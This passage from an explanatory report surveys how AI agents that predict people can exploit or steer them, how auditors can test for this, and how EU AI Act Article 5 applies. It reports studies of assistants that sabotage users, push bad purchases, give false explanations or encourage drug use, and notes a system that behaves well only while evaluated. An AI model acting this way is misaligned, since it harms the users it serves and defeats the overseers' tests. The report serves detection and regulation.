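In a simulation, three versions of the method slowed the drift in users' tastes without making recommendations noticeably less accurate. They didn't stop it, because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw, and even random recommendations caused some drift. The method removes the incentive to change people, but recommendations can still change them as a side effect. If the content someone already likes best also radicalises them, a path-specific recommender will still show it. Designers also usually need a simulation or strong assumptions to estimate what would have happened anyway, because experiments alone can't reveal it over several steps.

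Removing the incentive to influence people doesn't make an agent generous. MAX repaid investors early on only because this made them invest more. A short-sighted MAX, or a path-specific one that treated the investor's trust as delicate, would return nothing from the first round. Neither version would lure people into investing, but both would keep whatever people sent, so the objective would also need to guarantee investors a minimum payoff.

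### What happens to teaching

These methods can also prevent influence that people want. Suppose a pupil has time for ten problems and solves half of them. A lesson takes as long as two problems and raises the success rate to 80%, so the pupil solves 8 × 0.8 = 6.4 problems instead of 5. If the tutor's objective treats the pupil's knowledge as delicate, it scores the lesson as if the success rate were still 50%, which gives 8 × 0.5 = 4, and the tutor never teaches. A short-sighted tutor doesn't teach either, because the pupil solves no problems during the lesson. With MONA, an overseer could approve the lesson in advance, provided they could tell a good lesson from a bad one.

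The designer could let the agent change what a person knows but make it careful about changing their opinions. This would work for teaching arithmetic, but a news article can change both at once. Therapy is harder still, since its purpose is often to change how someone thinks and feels.

### Which version of the person counts

People's preferences change even when an agent never tries to influence them. Carroll, Foote and their coauthors describe Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later tells it to order some. Someone has to decide which instruction the assistant should obey. The researchers compared eight possible objectives and found problems with all of them.

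| Preferences that count | Main problem |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | The agent gains by making them easier to satisfy |
| Those they have at the end | Earlier objections don't count, so any successful persuasion pays |
| Those they had at the start | The agent may keep them from changing their mind |
| Those they would have had without the agent | The agent gets no credit for improving on them, and may still influence people |
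| Those at each moment, if the agent leaves their development unchanged | Often only doing nothing is allowed |
| Those they have now, ignoring the future | Clickbait still pays, and the agent is less capable |
| One version that the designer considers correct | The designer has to choose it, and the agent may still change the person |
| Every version they could have | Often only doing nothing is allowed |

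Training an assistant to satisfy the person's original preferences can go wrong in two ways. If someone starts out endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, a therapy chatbot with this objective may encourage those patterns even after the person would have begun to question them. The objective can also reward the assistant for influencing the person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek dreams of being a poet but would hate the life. An assistant that serves his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

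The rule in the last row of the table works like a payoff floor for each of a person's possible selves. The agent may influence the person only if none of those selves would be worse off than without the agent. This would allow a lesson that the pupil would value both before and after it, but an objection from one possible self could block almost any influence.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) replies that influence is unavoidable and not bad in itself, so designers should govern it responsibly instead of trying to eliminate it. That seems right for teaching and therapy, but it doesn't settle who should govern it. A company that earns money from engagement has a reason to approve of whatever changes increase it.

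*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) distinguishes changes of mind that an AI system should follow from those it might ignore. Training could give more weight to people's later answers if they changed their moral judgments after considering all the information, but should treat the variation as noise if their answers merely fluctuate. The designer therefore has to know why a person's answers changed, which again raises the difficulty of telling a mistake from a preference.

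Keeping the target preferences fixed isn't neutral either. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that a personalised assistant typically aims to satisfy the preferences it currently infers, so it doesn't allow for later changes in the user or in society. Heitzig and Potham avoid choosing which preferences to target by ignoring people's actual goals, but someone still has to decide which possible goals to include.

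Carroll, Foote and their coauthors doubt that there is one correct answer, but note that people manage to help one another acceptably without one. The choice also matters less when every version of the person would agree. An investor wants more money before, during and after the trust game, so a designer can set a minimum payoff without a theory of changing preferences. When a companion app changes what its users enjoy, the designer has no comparable measure that every version of the user would accept.

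## Testing for exploitation and limiting it in use

Even a carefully chosen training objective can produce an agent that exploits people, because designers can't foresee everything that will earn reward. So they also need to test how a finished agent uses its predictions, and to set limits that protect people from any exploitation the tests miss.

### Comparing an agent with and without its information

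Suppose a company's sales agent has a record of how each buyer has bargained in the past. To test whether the agent uses these records to help buyers or to exploit them, the company can let it see the records of a randomly chosen half of the buyers but not the rest. The company then compares how much the buyers and the seller gain in each group. The figures below are invented and use the earlier example of an item that costs the seller 60 and for which the buyer would pay at most 100.

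| What the agent does with the record | Seller gains | Buyer gains |
|---|---|---|
| Has no record | 18 | 22 |
| Opens higher with buyers who are easily anchored | 24 | 16 |
| Offers fast delivery to buyers who value it | 22 | 30 |
| Does both | 28 | 24 |

If an agent uses the record to open with a higher price, it gains 6 and the buyer loses 6, so it is using the record against the buyer. Both sides gain if it instead uses the record to offer fast delivery.

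An agent that does both is harder to judge. Buyers end up 2 better off than without the record, so the company could truthfully say they benefit. But buyers would gain another 6 if the agent used the record only for delivery. A tester can separate the two effects by hiding one kind of information at a time.

Researchers ran half of this test on the poker network AlphaExploitem by hiding its record of past hands and measuring how much its winnings fell. They didn't need to measure the opponent's payoff separately because poker is zero-sum. A network trained with records may behave oddly without one, so retraining it without records or giving it a typical person's record would be a fairer control.

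The same design would improve the trivia experiment in which Musaffar and colleagues had an AI assistant sabotage its team. A second set of teams could have had an assistant that gave just as many wrong answers, but at random moments. The difference between the two sets would show how much damage came from predicting people's trust.

The comparison detects only exploitation that depends on information about the individual. The agent that ordered symbols to make people press the space bar by mistake had no such information, so a tester would have had nothing to hide from it. To detect the use of habits that everyone shares, a tester has to change something else, such as the objective. Comparing MAX and FAIR, the two trustees with the same human model but different objectives, is one such test.

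The result also depends on what the tester measures and when. A test of MAX that stopped after two or three rounds might have found it generous. If a recommender changes what people enjoy, viewing time is a poor measure of their payoff. An agent can also pass while misleading people. Li and Yin's false explanations might have passed, because the helpful versions made people's decisions more accurate.

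### Why averages hide targeting

Suppose that giving an agent personal information makes 98% of people 1 point better off and the other 2% 30 points worse off. The average gain is 0.98 − 0.60 = 0.38 points, so the information helps according to the comparison test.

Reading a sample of conversations can miss the problem too. Suppose an assistant mistreats 2% of its users, and a reviewer reads 100 conversations, each from a different user chosen at random. Each conversation has a 98% chance of coming from someone the assistant treats well. The chance that all 100 do is

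0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

so the reviewer finds nothing about 13% of the time. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one mistreated user, the reviewer needs 149 conversations.

That calculation assumes that every conversation with a mistreated user reveals the problem. If only one in ten does, the rate falls to 0.2% and the reviewer finds nothing 82% of the time. A single bad conversation may not help much either, because it looks like an ordinary mistake. The reviewer has to find several to see what the affected users have in common.

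Testing susceptible groups separately makes the search much easier. The table compares a random sample of all users with samples from a group that makes up 10% of users.

| Where the reviewer looks | Share mistreated | Conversations needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| All users | 2% | 149 |
| All users, when one conversation in ten reveals the problem | 0.2% | 1,497 |
| A group that includes half of those mistreated | 10% | 29 |
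| A group that includes all of those mistreated | 20% | 14 |

Even a rough guess about who is susceptible saves a lot of work. Susceptible people might be those who use the assistant for hours every day, or who have mentioned debts or a recent bereavement.

A tester can also write pairs of simulated users who make the same request but differ in one trait. Williams and colleagues used such pairs to show that their assistant gave opposite advice to gullible and independent versions of the same person. The method doesn't rely on a susceptible user turning up in the sample, but it can detect exploitation only of traits that the tester thinks to vary.

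Finding real users who are susceptible requires sensitive information about them. A company that lists these users to protect them could also use the list to find its easiest targets, which is a good reason to have an outside auditor hold it.

### Looking for steering in people's choices

An auditor might not have access to the agent. In *Attractor Inversion*, George and colleagues propose a three-step audit that looks for signs of steering in records of what people chose. They studied the two tasks described earlier, in which an agent controlled either the rewards behind two squares or the order of symbols.

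1. The auditor fits a very small recurrent neural network, with only four internal units, to a user's record of choices and rewards.
2. The auditor calculates where the network's preference would settle if the user kept choosing a particular square and kept finding nothing. This resting place is called a fixed point, and it is an attractor if nearby preferences move towards it.
3. The auditor compares the fixed point with those of people whom nobody was steering, and flags the user if it lies outside the normal range.

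The measure is roughly how much someone would still like an option after a long run of disappointments. Small networks suit this purpose because a researcher can plot how the networks' preferences change from round to round. *Characterizing attractor geometry in human decision making via low-dimensional RNNs* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2024) had also applied this approach to human choices.

The fixed point was −0.24 without steering and +1.11 with it (p < 0.001). If these are log-odds, where zero means no preference, they correspond to choosing one of the squares 44% and 75% of the time. George and colleagues report in a second account of the work that the fixed points following a reward did not change significantly (p = 0.396). This fits the behavior of the original agent, which rewarded the target only occasionally once people preferred it. Steering seems to have made people more tolerant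 of going unrewarded.

But irregular rewards could have the same effect even when nobody is steering people. An angler who usually waits an hour for a bite has good reason to keep going after 50 minutes without one. A flag might therefore mean only that a service's rewards are unpredictable.

A fixed point can also move much further than behaviour does. In the symbol task, the fixed point for the rare symbol moved from −2.81 to +1.32, although people had made only about two extra errors on average. The fixed point describes what would happen after a long run of the same symbol, and rare symbols seldom came in runs.

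George and colleagues also claim that a person's fixed points before any steering predict how susceptible they will be, with a correlation of −0.60. Squaring that gives 0.36, so the baseline accounts for a little over a third of the variation in susceptibility between people. The 36% of people who resisted steering had almost no preference to begin with.

This result may be less impressive than it sounds if susceptibility means how far a person's fixed point moved. Suppose everyone ended at 1.11 wherever they began. Someone who started at −1 would move 2.11, and someone who started at 0.5 would move 0.61. Susceptibility would then fall by 1 for every one-unit increase in baseline, even though the agent had steered everyone to the same place. The reported slope of −0.86 is close to −1.

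A field test would have to follow the same people before and during steering. The original two-choice experiment doesn't allow this comparison because its steered volunteers faced the agent from the start. Researchers could recruit consenting users of a real service, randomly assign some to a recommender that steers, and have auditors try to identify those users from the logs alone. The test would also need to include ordinary disruptions, such as a redesigned home page, to see whether they cause false alarms.

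When few users are steered, even a low false-alarm rate can make most of an audit's flags wrong. Suppose a service steers 100 of its 10,000 users, and the audit flags 90% of them but also 5% of everyone else. It would flag 90 people correctly and 495 wrongly, so only about 15% of the flags would be right. That is too unreliable to tell individual users that they were manipulated. It might still be enough to justify investigating the company, since a service that steered nobody would produce about 500 flags and this one produces 585. But the auditor would need to know the false-alarm rate precisely and have records from people who were not steered. A service that has always used the same recommender may have no such records.

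George and colleagues suggest using the predictions to identify people at risk before manipulation begins. An operator that wanted to steer people could use the same predictions to choose whom to target.

### Do disclosure, data limits and warnings work?

Most of the evidence on these protections is indirect, because it comes from experiments that set out to measure something else.

Since 2 August 2026, chatbots in the EU have had to tell users they are talking to an AI, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Knowing this can make people warier, but it gives them little protection against an agent that predicts them well. The students in Wang and colleagues' study knew their rock-paper-scissors opponent was an AI, and nearly all still lost to it. In Fu and colleagues' bargaining game, people were about as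 willing to accept a low offer from an AI as from a person. Wariness is also a disadvantage if the AI is a fair partner.

People who are told that the other party is an AI still don't know what it is trying to achieve. *EU Commission Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* (2025) accepts in a footnote that deceptive techniques may distort people's behaviour despite such notices. The volunteers whom Sabour and colleagues' assistants pushed towards bad purchases would have learned more from a notice that the assistant earned points for a particular product. The same experiment could test this with three groups: one given no notice, one told that the assistant is an AI, and one told about its target.

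Limits on personal data work best against agents that need a long record. The poker system CS-RNR, for example, needed thousands of hands to find small errors in most of its opponents. If a poker site deleted its records every few hundred hands, such an agent would have little more data on its regular opponents than on new ones. Deletion would do nothing against tactics that work on everybody, and it would not have stopped the approval-trained chat assistants, which recognised susceptible users from clues in the conversation itself.

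EU law already limits some uses of personal data. In a 2023 case involving Meta, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a large social network needs users' consent to base personalised advertising on their activity elsewhere. The European Commission expects such rules to help prevent personalised manipulation, but this expectation is a legal judgment rather than a measured effect. Deleting data also prevents useful predictions, such as which buyers want fast delivery.

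Warnings have had mixed results. Takenami and colleagues tested four language models as buyers, and warnings about anchoring fully protected only one of them. In the valuation study they cite, warnings didn't remove the effect in people. These warnings named the exact tactic in advance, which a real service is unlikely to do.

Feedback on results may protect people better than a warning. Rock-paper-scissors players who could see the score escaped exploitation by the simpler bots, and the trivia teams relied less on their assistant as its mistakes accumulated. Two other kinds of feedback would be easy to test. A shop could show buyers what others paid for the same item, and a video service could show viewers how they rated their evenings alongside the hours they watched.

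Training gives people practice at spotting manipulation. Some employers send staff fake phishing messages, which the Commission cites as an example of manipulation unlikely to do significant harm. But someone who has learned to recognise one tactic may still fall for another. A fair test of training would let the agent relearn from the trained users, as a commercial system could.

### What Article 5 prohibits

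Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans certain uses of AI, and two of the bans concern manipulation and exploitation. The bans took effect on 2 February 2025, as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur notes in *Prohibited practices*.

- **Article 5(1)(a)** covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The technique must aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
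- **Article 5(1)(b)** covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Again, the aim or effect must be to distort behaviour materially.

Both bans apply only if the practice causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A company that breaks them faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

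The comparison test could give a regulator some of the evidence it needs. A control group whose agent doesn't use the suspected technique shows what people would otherwise have decided. The test doesn't show that the technique was manipulative or that the harm was significant, so the regulator would have to establish those separately.

The ban can apply even if nobody intends the manipulation. In its guidelines, the Commission notes that a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training data or from human feedback, and cites the paper on manipulation by Carroll, Chan and colleagues. The ban could therefore cover an assistant like the one that encouraged drug use. It generally does not cover incidental manipulation if the company has taken suitable precautions. The Commission also gives the example of a system that detects when it is being evaluated and behaves well until the evaluation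 ends, which would defeat most of the tests described above.

The European Commission's guidelines on prohibited AI practices are not binding. The Court of Justice has the final say on what the law means (European Commission, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025).

### Ordinary biases and games

Anchoring, the sunk cost fallacy and other biases that nearly everyone has don't count as vulnerabilities under Article 5(1)(b), because they don't come from age, disability or a particular social or economic situation. The Commission treats loneliness the same way, since anyone can be lonely. Article 5(1)(a), which covers manipulative techniques, can still apply, because the Commission describes these techniques as typically designed to exploit cognitive biases. A system that used the sunk cost fallacy to keep people watching would violate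 Article 5(1)(a) only if it met all the other conditions, including significant harm.

That condition excludes many of the effects measured in experiments. Suppose a pricing agent uses anchoring to get each of a million customers to pay €2 more. The ban would probably not apply, because although the Commission considers the number of people affected relevant, it also says that the harm to each individual must be material and significant. EU consumer law might apply, because it prohibits misleading and aggressive practices without requiring significant harm.

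Regulators will usually consider how a technique affects the average member of the group it targets, so they could miss a system that mistreats 2% of its users. To account for this, the Commission lets authorities consider specific individuals when the manipulation is highly personalised.

Article 5 has no general exemption for games, but the Commission gives weight to whether people are aware of an attempt to influence them and can freely choose it. In one of its examples, an app that teaches languages with subliminal techniques isn't manipulative if users know about them and consent. People who are told they're playing poker against an AI know that it will try to bluff them, so by the same reasoning, ordinary bluffing in a game for small stakes should be lawful, though a program that poses as a human and wins someone's savings would be much harder to defend.

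Consent to a game doesn't cover everything its designer does to keep people playing. The Commission's example under Article 5(1)(b) is a game that studies each child's behaviour and creates personalised, unpredictable rewards to encourage compulsive play. This game exploits the child's difficulty in stopping, whereas a chess program that sets a trap for a child exploits a weakness in the child's play, which is part of chess.

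### The position in late 2026

According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an EU regulation that amended the AI Act in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems but left everything that already applied in place. The bans on manipulation and exploitation therefore still stand. The amendment also banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, with effect from 2 December. The wording of these two bans, given in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), does not concern predicting people's habits.

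National authorities enforce Article 5, and anyone affected can complain to them. In September, Denmark's agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, announced in *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026) that it had finished its first inspections for prohibited practices, including in the telemarketing industry. The Commission's AI Office, which monitors the companies that develop AI models, is adding 38 staff, according to McNeil's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). The risks it oversees include "harmful manipulation", cyber-attacks and loss of control.
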